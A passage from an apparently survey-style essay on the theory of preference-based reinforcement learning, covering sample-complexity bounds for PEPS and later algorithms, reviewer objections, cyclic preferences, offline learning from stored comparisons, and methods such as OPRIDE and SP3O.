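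$$\varepsilon_s=\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{\mu(s)\,S\,H}}.$$

With 20 states, five steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error can be as large as 0.05 in a state that the robot can reach in one run out of 100, but only 0.005 in one that it can reach every time. The version with equal targets allows an error of at most 0.01 in every state.

### How large the bounds are

The table applies the bounds to this problem, again with four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures are useful for comparing the bounds but not for deciding how much data to collect.

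| Algorithm | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| PPS | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 200,000 | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 1 million |
| PEPS with equal targets | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 200,000 | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ = 200 million + 800 million |
| PEPS without targets | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ = 800,000 | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ = 4 million + 800 million |
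| Lower bound for any algorithm | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 8,000 | $HSA/\varepsilon^2$ = 40,000 |

All three upper bounds require more than Assumption 1. PPS and PEPS with equal targets use a bandit algorithm by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues that requires strong stochastic transitivity. PEPS without targets uses Beat the Mean, which also requires the stochastic triangle inequality.

At four seconds per answer, 200,000 comparisons would take a person more than 200 hours, for a problem with only 80 combinations of state and action. The lower bound corresponds to about nine hours. The first figure is 25 times larger because making each step's error small enough multiplies the number of comparisons by $H^2$. Still, 200,000 is far fewer than the around 100 trillion comparisons needed, by the same kind of estimate, if every policy is treated as an option.

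The constants also depend on $C_0$. The bandits have to measure margins as small as $C_0\varepsilon/H$, so the number of comparisons grows as $1/C_0^2$. If $C_0$ is 0.25, the 200,000 comparisons become 3.2 million.

Xu and colleagues compare the two versions of PEPS by their leading terms, the ones that grow fastest as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. By this measure, dropping the targets cuts the steps by a factor of $H/\varepsilon$, or 50 in the example, and multiplies the comparisons by $S/H$, or 4. But most of the steps in the example come from the lower-order term $S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$, which is the same in both versions. The total therefore falls only from 1 billion steps to 804 million, while the number of comparisons still quadruples.

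This term counts the steps needed to learn to reach the states, with eight million practice runs for each of the 20 states. A robot that took one step per second would need about 25 years to complete them, and including the logarithms would raise the figure to more than a trillion steps. In the version without targets, the term dominates until $\varepsilon$ falls below $1/(HS^2)$, or 0.0005 in the example. At that value, the bound on comparisons is 32 billion.

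The figure of 800,000 comparisons also depends on correcting the algorithm. As written, PEPS without targets asks the person for a comparison whenever it has a pair of runs, until the practice runs end. The proof limits the comparisons only by the total number of practice runs, about 160 million here. A simple fix is to stop asking about a state after a fixed number of answers. A two-phase version in the paper's appendix does something similar. It first learns to reach the states, then estimates how often it can reach each one and sets a target for the comparisons there.

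#### Compared with learning from rewards

When the paper came out, its best bound on the number of comparisons needed matched the best known bound on the number of runs needed to learn from numerical rewards. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that their result was close to optimal. A reviewer doubted that it was fair to compare the two bounds, because the paper limits the whole return to 1, whereas much of the literature allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, and because the paper counts states separately for each step.

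The rate for numerical rewards is now settled at $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs, again without logarithms, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Here $S$ counts the states available at each step, and returns can be as high as $H$. In those units, the example has four states and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which gives 8,000 runs. This equals the table's lower bound on comparisons, so the bound for preferences is a factor of $H^2$ above what an agent with numerical rewards needs. A better algorithm or proof might close the gap.

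### Experiments on small problems

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in two simulated environments. In one, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid from the top left to the bottom right by moving right or down, and three randomly chosen cells each carry a reward of 1/3. The other consists of randomly generated problems with five steps and four states at each step. A program compared the runs using the logistic model, at a temperature of 0.001 or 1.

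The baselines were dueling posterior sampling and EPMC, the older method that explores partly at random. Each method had a fixed budget of two to eight runs per state, and the researchers then measured the value of its current policy. They repeated every experiment 32 times.

PEPS did best in both environments. In the random problems, it led by more than two standard deviations. In the grid world at temperature 0.001, it almost always found the exact optimal policy. At temperature 1, the results of all three methods varied a lot.

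The grid world results make sense given the comparison budget. Moves are deterministic and unequal returns differ by at least 1/3, so at temperature 0.001 practically every informative answer is correct. At temperature 1, a run that collects one more reward wins only 58% of the time. Establishing that this run is better with 95% confidence takes about 270 comparisons, by the same bound that gave 185 for a 60% win rate, but the largest budget for the whole grid was about 60.

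In a noisier test, the program followed a linear model with a slope of 0.01, and PEPS lost its advantage in the grid world. At that slope, one extra reward raises the chance of winning to just 50.3%, a difference that would take about 166,000 comparisons to detect. PEPS still beat the other methods in the random problems, probably because returns there are several times larger and so differ more.

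PEPS also did better than its competitors when the program always picked the higher return. Assumption 1 is not guaranteed to hold in randomly generated problems with such a judge, so this result suggests that violations as harmful as the one in the cup example may be uncommon, at least in problems of this kind.

There are two reasons to discount PEPS's lead over the other two methods. The researchers tried as many as 108 combinations of settings for PEPS but ran the others with fixed settings. The version of PEPS they tested also differed from the algorithm in the theorems. It used Q-learning instead of EULER because Q-learning is faster to compute, and it divided a fixed budget among the states. In the random problems it had at most 160 runs, or 80 comparisons, whereas the bound for a problem of that size is in the hundreds of thousands. The experiments therefore show that a practical variant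 of PEPS can learn from very little data in tiny problems, but they don't test the guarantee.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the method as effective "when it is applied to real-world problems".

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its four reviews. One reviewer thought the experiments on "toy settings" distracted from the analysis and wanted either a serious test, ideally with real people, or less emphasis on the experiments. The experiments in the published version still used no comparisons made by people. The area chair recommended acceptance and valued the technical contribution of Xu and colleagues, but did not believe it made PbRL more practical at that stage.

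Several reviewers thought Assumption 1 was too strong. One cited decades of behavioural economics as evidence that real people won't satisfy it, and asked how the bounds would change if the assumption failed slightly. Another argued that anyone able to give preferences that never lose a good policy could probably also write a good reward function.

That second argument is weak. The person in Assumption 1 doesn't have to know the value of any policy, because she only compares runs, and people can often do that without assigning numbers. But when chance affects the outcome, the assumption requires an unrealistic pattern of errors. Under the linear model, with returns between 0 and 1 and the steepest slope that always gives valid probabilities, a run that is better by 0.1 wins only 55% of the time. A person who can plainly see such a difference will pick the better run far more often, so win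 rates will no longer reliably reflect the policies' values.

#### Settling for a mixture

A reviewer also questioned whether the three-policy cycle justifies Assumption 1. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) showed that even when no single policy beats all the others, there is always a *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of policies that has at least an even chance against each of them. According to the reviewer, the cycle is a reason to adopt the assumption only if this mixture has a poor value.

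In the cycle, it doesn't. The mixture uses policy 2 in 71% of runs, policy 0 in 24% and policy 1 in 5%. Its value is about 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the best policy. But the cup example supports Xu and colleagues, because the hurrying policy has a low value and is still both the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner.

Chen and colleagues make a weaker assumption, requiring only that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. The hurrying policy in the same example meets this condition. Under their assumption, an algorithm can therefore find the policy that people prefer most often, but that policy may not have the highest value.

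#### Comparisons as votes

The area chair's main objection was that PPS and PEPS count a preference for one run as a vote for the policy that produced it. The area chair saw no good reason for this and thought that the purpose of comparing runs is to learn about the reward, from which an algorithm can calculate the values of policies. For example, a person who prefers a lucky quick run to a slow one shows that she likes speed, but not that she would accept the spills that come with it.

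Much of the later theory starts from rewards. For instance, *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) applies the logistic model to differences in return. This approach can handle both the cup and the cycle if the choice model is right and the answers are noisy enough to reveal the sizes of the differences. But it requires a formula for how a person's error rate depends on the returns, while PEPS requires only a guarantee that the better policy wins by a large enough margin.

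*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) keeps the votes but has the person compare batches of runs. Suppose a risky action returns 10 in one run out of ten and 0.5 otherwise, while a safe action always returns 1. The risky action returns 1.45 on average but wins only 10% of comparisons between single runs. If the person compares the average of seven risky runs with the average of seven safe ones, the risky action wins whenever at least one of its runs returns 10, which happens 52% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best action always becomes the Condorcet winner once the batches are large enough.

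In a small simulated problem of this type, their algorithm found the best policy with large batches but settled on a worse one with batches of two or four runs. It also did better than a version of PEPS adapted to batches, for every amount of exploration they allowed PEPS. Their algorithm stops comparing actions once it is clear which is better, whereas PEPS uses a fixed number of runs for each state.

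Zhang and colleagues think that comparing batches of reasonable size is not much harder than comparing single runs. I doubt this holds for an example like this one, because the person has to judge how much better the one excellent run is to decide whether it makes up for six slightly disappointing ones. Avoiding that kind of judgement was one reason for using comparisons.

#### Dependence on the bandit algorithm

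A reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper complained that much of the technical substance was hidden in the dueling bandit algorithms. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) similarly criticized the guarantee for depending on a bandit algorithm that works only under conditions such as strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Abdelkareem and colleagues also list this among the main limitations. This dependence is less restrictive than it sounds, because two of the three bounds don't need the triangle inequality, and a better bandit algorithm would improve PPS and PEPS without changing the rest of the proof.

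Both algorithms also treat every state separately, which is a harder limitation to remove. What the robot learns about carrying a cup past one chair doesn't help it with the next, and Chen and colleagues warn that such methods can fail when there are very many states. A robot that sees the room through a camera will almost never receive exactly the same image twice, so it couldn't collect the two runs from the same state that PEPS needs for a single comparison.

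## Guarantees for large problems and fixed data

Xu and colleagues' 2020 paper left four tasks for later work: proving finite-time regret bounds, handling problems with too many states to list, allowing for errors in Assumption 1, and testing PEPS more widely. Researchers have made the most progress on the first two, mainly by replacing Assumption 1 with a formula for how people choose between runs.

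### Comparing the most uncertain pair

Whereas PEPS treats every state separately, Pacchiano and colleagues describe a whole run by $d$ known features, such as its average speed and whether anything spilled. They assume that the return is a weighted sum of these features and that answers follow the logistic model. Only the weights are unknown, so one comparison provides information about every run with similar features.

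After each answer, the algorithm computes the most likely weights and a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that the answers haven't ruled out. This gives an estimate of the difference in value between any two policies, with a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm then takes three steps:

- Set aside every policy that is worse than some other policy by more than the margin.
- From the rest, pick the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
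- Run both and ask the person which run she prefers.

Suppose the estimate puts the quick policy 0.5 below the slow one, with a margin of 0.8. The quick policy could still be better, so it is kept. A policy of walking in circles that is 5 below the slow one, with a margin of 1, is discarded because the gap is larger than the margin.

This rule keeps regret low because the best policy almost certainly stays in the set. Any other policy that stays has an estimated value at most one margin below the best, and the estimate can be off by up to another margin. The algorithm chose the pair with the widest margin, so each policy in the pair is worse than the best by at most twice that margin. Regret from a comparison can therefore be large only when the comparison is also very informative.

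If the transition probabilities are known, the bound on regret after $T$ rounds grows as $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, where $1/\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in return. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. If the agent has to learn the transitions, the proof requires the number of states to be finite, and the bound grows with that number.

The optimistic planning algorithm that Chen and colleagues published in 2022 removes this restriction. It also compares the most uncertain pair of nearly optimal policies, but it assumes only that the preference probabilities and the transitions belong to known classes of functions. The bound depends on the *eluder dimension* of each class, which is roughly the number of times a learner can still predict the next example wrongly after fitting all the earlier ones. For weighted sums of $d$ features,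 this is about $d$.

In this set-up, preferences don't have to come from a reward, so the bound is on regret measured in win rates. A policy with low regret can therefore have a low value, like the hurrying policy in the cup example.

### Avoiding a search through all policies

Finding the most uncertain pair of policies is computationally hard. The room with twenty stopping places has about 550 billion pairs of deterministic policies, and dynamic programming can't search them efficiently because the uncertainty about a pair isn't a sum of separate contributions from each step. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that earlier algorithms with regret bounds of this kind are intractable even when there are only a few states, though the bounds do show that comparisons contain enough information for learning.

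Wu and Sun replace the search with random noise. Their algorithm fits a reward to the person's answers, then adds noise both to that reward and during value iteration. The noise is larger where data are scarce, so an action the agent has rarely tried sometimes looks excellent, and the agent tries it. The noisy reward still assigns a number to each step, so dynamic programming works again. The person compares a run of the newest policy with a run of the previous one, because two runs of the same policy would look more and more alike as it converged.

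The algorithm also skips questions whose answers it can predict. It draws pairs of plausible reward functions, uses each to calculate the difference in reward between the two runs, and asks the person only if the two results differ, on average, by more than a threshold. If the threshold is $T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ up to ½, the regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of questions as $T^{2\beta}$, ignoring other factors. Over a million rounds, $\beta=1/4$ gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 questions, and $\beta=1/2$ gives a regret of 1,000 with a million questions. No algorithm can achieve a better trade-off as $T$ grows.

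The table compares the bounds without logarithms. $H$, $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of steps, states and actions. The factor $\gamma$ grows with the square root of $\kappa$ and with the size of the reward weights.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Leading terms of the regret | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known transitions | Logistic answers, $d$ features per run | $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ | No |
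| The same, unknown transitions | As above, with a finite list of states | $\kappa d\sqrt{T}+H^2\sqrt{SAdT}+H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ | No |
| Chen and colleagues, linear case | Preferences linear in $d_1$ features, transitions in $d_2$ | $d_1\sqrt{T}+d_2\sqrt{HT}$, in win rates | No |
| Wu and Sun, asking every round | Rewards and transitions linear in $d$ features, known choice model | $d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T}$ | Yes, for logistic answers |

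"Efficient" here means that the running time grows polynomially, but the guarantee can still be too weak to be useful for a problem of realistic size. The last bound has another term, $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3$, which doesn't grow with $T$. In the earlier example with 20 states, four actions and five steps, $d$ is 80 and this term exceeds $10^{23}$. A round can lose at most 10, so for the first $10^{22}$ rounds the bound is larger than the maximum possible loss. The algorithm may do much better than the bound, and Wu and Sun expect that a better analysis could reduce the dependence on $d$ and $H$.

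### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Another approach converts a person's answers into rewards for an existing algorithm. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) does this with an interface between the person and the learner. The interface stores one reference run and a confidence set of reward functions. When the learner requests the reward of a new run, the interface checks how much the reward difference between that run and the reference varies across the set.

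If the candidate reward functions nearly agree on the difference in return between two runs, the interface reports that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, it has people compare the two runs many times and uses the choice model to convert the share of answers into a difference in return. It then discards the reward functions that don't fit this estimate.

The learner needs no more runs than it would with observed rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how hard the reward function is to learn and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on the number of runs.

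People may still have to make a very large number of comparisons. In the paper's main example for a finite list of states, they compare single actions by their immediate reward. This requires on the order of $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the choice curve. For the same 20 states, with $\varepsilon$ at a tenth of the highest possible return, that is about 17 million.

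These comparisons also require an unusual kind of judgement, because the person must ignore later consequences, which the learner works out by itself. The person should prefer walking quickly with a full cup (−1) to walking slowly (−2), even if walking quickly leads to a spill. Taking the spill into account would mislead the robot, although ignoring it would mislead preference-based policy iteration.

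#### Why the choice model has to be known

The reduction also requires the right formula for how people choose. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80%, and A to C 90.3%. The logistic model fits these figures exactly with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve, which is steeper for small differences and flattens out for large ones, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

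Now the agent has to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A 61% of the time and C otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.02 under the logistic model, which makes B better, but 0.005 under the other curve, which makes the gamble better. Further comparisons of A, B and C can't determine which option is better. (The proof by Wang and colleagues swaps the two probabilities, which would make B better under both curves.) The wrong choice loses little here because the options are nearly equal under both curves, but a larger error in the choice model could lead to a much worse decision.

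### Learning from stored comparisons

In medicine and other settings where trying out a bad policy is dangerous, an agent may have to learn from runs and comparisons that someone has already collected. An agent that explores can be optimistic about a promising policy, because trying it shows how good it is. With fixed data, the agent cannot test its estimates this way, so in most of the theory it uses *pessimism*, judging each policy by the least favourable reward in the confidence set.

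Suppose two reward functions fit the stored answers equally well. Compared with the policy that produced the data, policy A is better by 3 under the first function and by 2 under the second. Policy B is better by 8 under the first but worse by 4 under the second. An optimistic agent would choose B, and a pessimistic one would choose A.

In 2023, Banghua Zhu and colleagues proved that choosing a policy to maximise the most likely reward function can fail in cases where a pessimistic method works. That year, Wenhao Zhan and colleagues proved that a pessimistic algorithm can use a polynomial number of comparisons to find a policy nearly as good as any the data cover.

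*Coverage* describes how well the stored data represent what a policy would do. If a good policy takes a certain action in 20% of its steps and the data contain it in 2%, the ratio of the two frequencies is 10. A simple coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. If the data never contain something the policy does, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee provides no useful bound. For example, stored comparisons of robots that always hurried can't show how good it is to walk slowly.

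#### OPRIDE

A large collection of runs may come with no comparisons at all, in which case the algorithm can choose which stored runs to ask about. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that earlier methods waste questions on details of the reward that don't affect the best policy. OPRIDE trains several reward models, computes a value function $V_i$ from each, and picks the two runs with the largest

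$$\big|(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\big|.$$

Comparing two value functions on the gap between a pair of runs is more useful than comparing them on each run separately. Suppose one function gives runs A, B and C values of 8, 9 and 5, and the other gives them 2, 3 and 5. The values differ by 6 for both A and B, but both functions put B ahead of A by 1, so this pair scores 0. The pair A and C scores 6, because one function puts A ahead by 3 and the other puts C ahead by 3.

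After its queries are answered, OPRIDE fits a reward function and trains a policy on the stored runs. As a practical form of pessimism, it lowers the discount factor where its value estimates vary most, so uncertain future rewards count for less. The theory analyses a different algorithm, which uses explicit confidence sets and worst-case values, so it supports the idea behind OPRIDE more than this implementation.

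OPRIDE performed well on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with as few as ten comparisons. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so most of the information in the policy must come from the stored runs. In 2023, Anqi Li and colleagues found that offline algorithms can learn good policies from common benchmark data even when the rewards are wrong, because staying close to the data keeps the agent's behaviour sensible. Ten comparisons may therefore be far too few if most of the stored runs are bad.

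### Feedback on whole outcomes

The guarantees so far for learning from whole runs assume that the reward or the preferences have a fairly simple form. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) drops most of this structure and studies an agent that learns only the total reward at the end of each run. The algorithm needs on the order of $C_{cov}\,dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs, where $d$ measures the complexity of the function classes it uses. The *coverability* $C_{cov}$ is the best coverage coefficient that any single dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration. It depends on the environment but not on the reward. The paper also extends the approach to comparisons that follow the logistic model, with equivalent efficiency.

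The same paper proves that an agent can need exponentially more runs when it sees only the total reward instead of each reward. In one problem with just two steps and known transitions, it needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs if it sees every reward, but a number that grows exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total.

A simpler example shows that an agent can learn much faster from separate rewards than from their total. Suppose an agent sets 20 switches, and the first reward is 1/40 for each correct switch. The second reward brings the total to 1 if every switch is correct and to ½ otherwise. An agent that sees the first reward can flip one switch at a time and find the right setting within 21 runs. An agent that sees only totals gets ½ for all but one of about a million settings, so it needs around half a million runs on average. Comparing the totals of two runs doesn't help either,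 because almost every pair is tied.

Learning from preferences is therefore not much harder than learning from rewards when the total reward has a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few known features. But it can be exponentially harder when only the individual rewards have a simple form.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* also warns that the usual practice of fitting a reward first and then exploring with it can fail, because a wrong reward can keep the agent in a region where no new data contradict it. In the worst case, the agent never learns. The paper's algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together, but that requires a difficult nested optimisation. The paper offers a simpler version for deterministic environments.

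### When one run is much better

Many of these bounds also grow exponentially with the range of possible returns. The logistic curve flattens as the difference between returns grows, so $\kappa$ rises from about 5 when returns differ by at most 1 to about 150 when they differ by up to 5 and about 22,000 when they differ by up to 10. The number of comparisons in the reduction grows with $\kappa^2$, and $\kappa^2$ is almost 500 million in the last case.

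The difficulty comes from comparing good runs with a fixed, much worse reference run instead of with each other. If the reference has a return of 0, a run with a return of 9 loses to it about once in 8,100 comparisons, and a run with a return of 10 about once in 22,000. Telling the two runs apart this way would take tens of thousands of answers. If people compare them directly, they prefer the better one 73% of the time, and a few dozen answers are usually enough.

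The obvious remedy is to compare good runs with other good runs. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a proof could use the curve's slope near the relevant differences instead of its smallest slope anywhere. Wu and Sun already compare recent policies with each other, but their bound still contains the worst-case $\kappa$.

In 2025, Mingyu Chen and colleagues proved a bound that grows only polynomially with the reward range. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, repeatedly replaces the policy it compares against with a better one. The result applies to language models, with a whole answer treated as a single action, so it doesn't cover a robot that also has to learn how its environment works.

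### Preferences that form cycles

Xu and colleagues' third task, allowing for errors in Assumption 1, has received less direct attention. A small change to their proof shows how much such errors could add to the loss. Suppose the better policy's winning margin can fall short of the required amount by up to $\eta$. If the bandit algorithm still finds an action that no other beats by much, PPS can lose an extra $\eta/C_0$ at each step, or $H\eta/C_0$ in total. With five steps and $C_0=0.25$, even a shortfall of one percentage point in the win rates ($\eta=0.01$) can add a loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

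A different response is to drop the reward and look for the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of policies that no other policy beats more than half the time. It is an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the winner is the player whose run the person prefers.

In the three-policy cycle, each policy's share of the mixture is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Policy 2 gets the largest share because the margin between policies 0 and 1 is 0.30, compared with 0.10 between policies 1 and 2 and 0.02 between policies 0 and 2.

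Wang and colleagues point out that the assumption about win rates that Chen and colleagues made in 2022 is always true, because the policy can be random. The optimistic planning algorithm was therefore already searching for a von Neumann winner.

Wang and colleagues show that ordinary reward-based methods can find a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that is preferred at least half the time against any other, if preferences depend only on a run's final state, such as how clean a kitchen is. Two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. After each pair of runs, the copy whose final state the person prefers gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Each copy's rewards change as its opponent improves, so the method uses algorithms designed for changing rewards. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons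 to get within $\varepsilon$ of a winner, and it runs efficiently. If preferences depend on the whole run, they still bound the number of comparisons, but the algorithm has to search through all plausible models of the environment and the preferences.

The idea also works with neural networks. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to summarise text by looking for an equilibrium of this kind instead of maximising a learned reward.

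A von Neumann winner suits a group whose preferences form a cycle. For the three people whose rankings of three runs contradicted each other, the winning policy produces each run a third of the time, so each person gets her favourite equally often. But if most people prefer quick runs, the winning policy always produces quick runs, however strongly the minority feels. Like other methods that count wins, it does not account for how bad a spill is.

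### Wider tests

Later researchers have mostly tested new algorithms rather than PEPS. One of the most recent is SP3O by Assmus and colleagues, which trains a neural network directly on comparisons of short clips, without a reward model. It collects several answers for each pair and converts the share favoring one clip into a difference in return. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, while limiting how far the policy can change in one update. SP3O can handle random environments and clips that start in different states, which many earlier methods without a reward model couldn't.

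Under the assumptions of the SP3O paper, clips give the same update direction as whole runs, up to a constant factor. The theory also predicts that clips can be too short or too long, and a small experiment supported this prediction. These results are more modest than a bound on the number of comparisons needed for a nearly optimal policy, but they apply to a program that people can run. In simulated robot control and language-model training, SP3O beat three other methods that don't use reward models in most settings, and its lead was larger on longer tasks.
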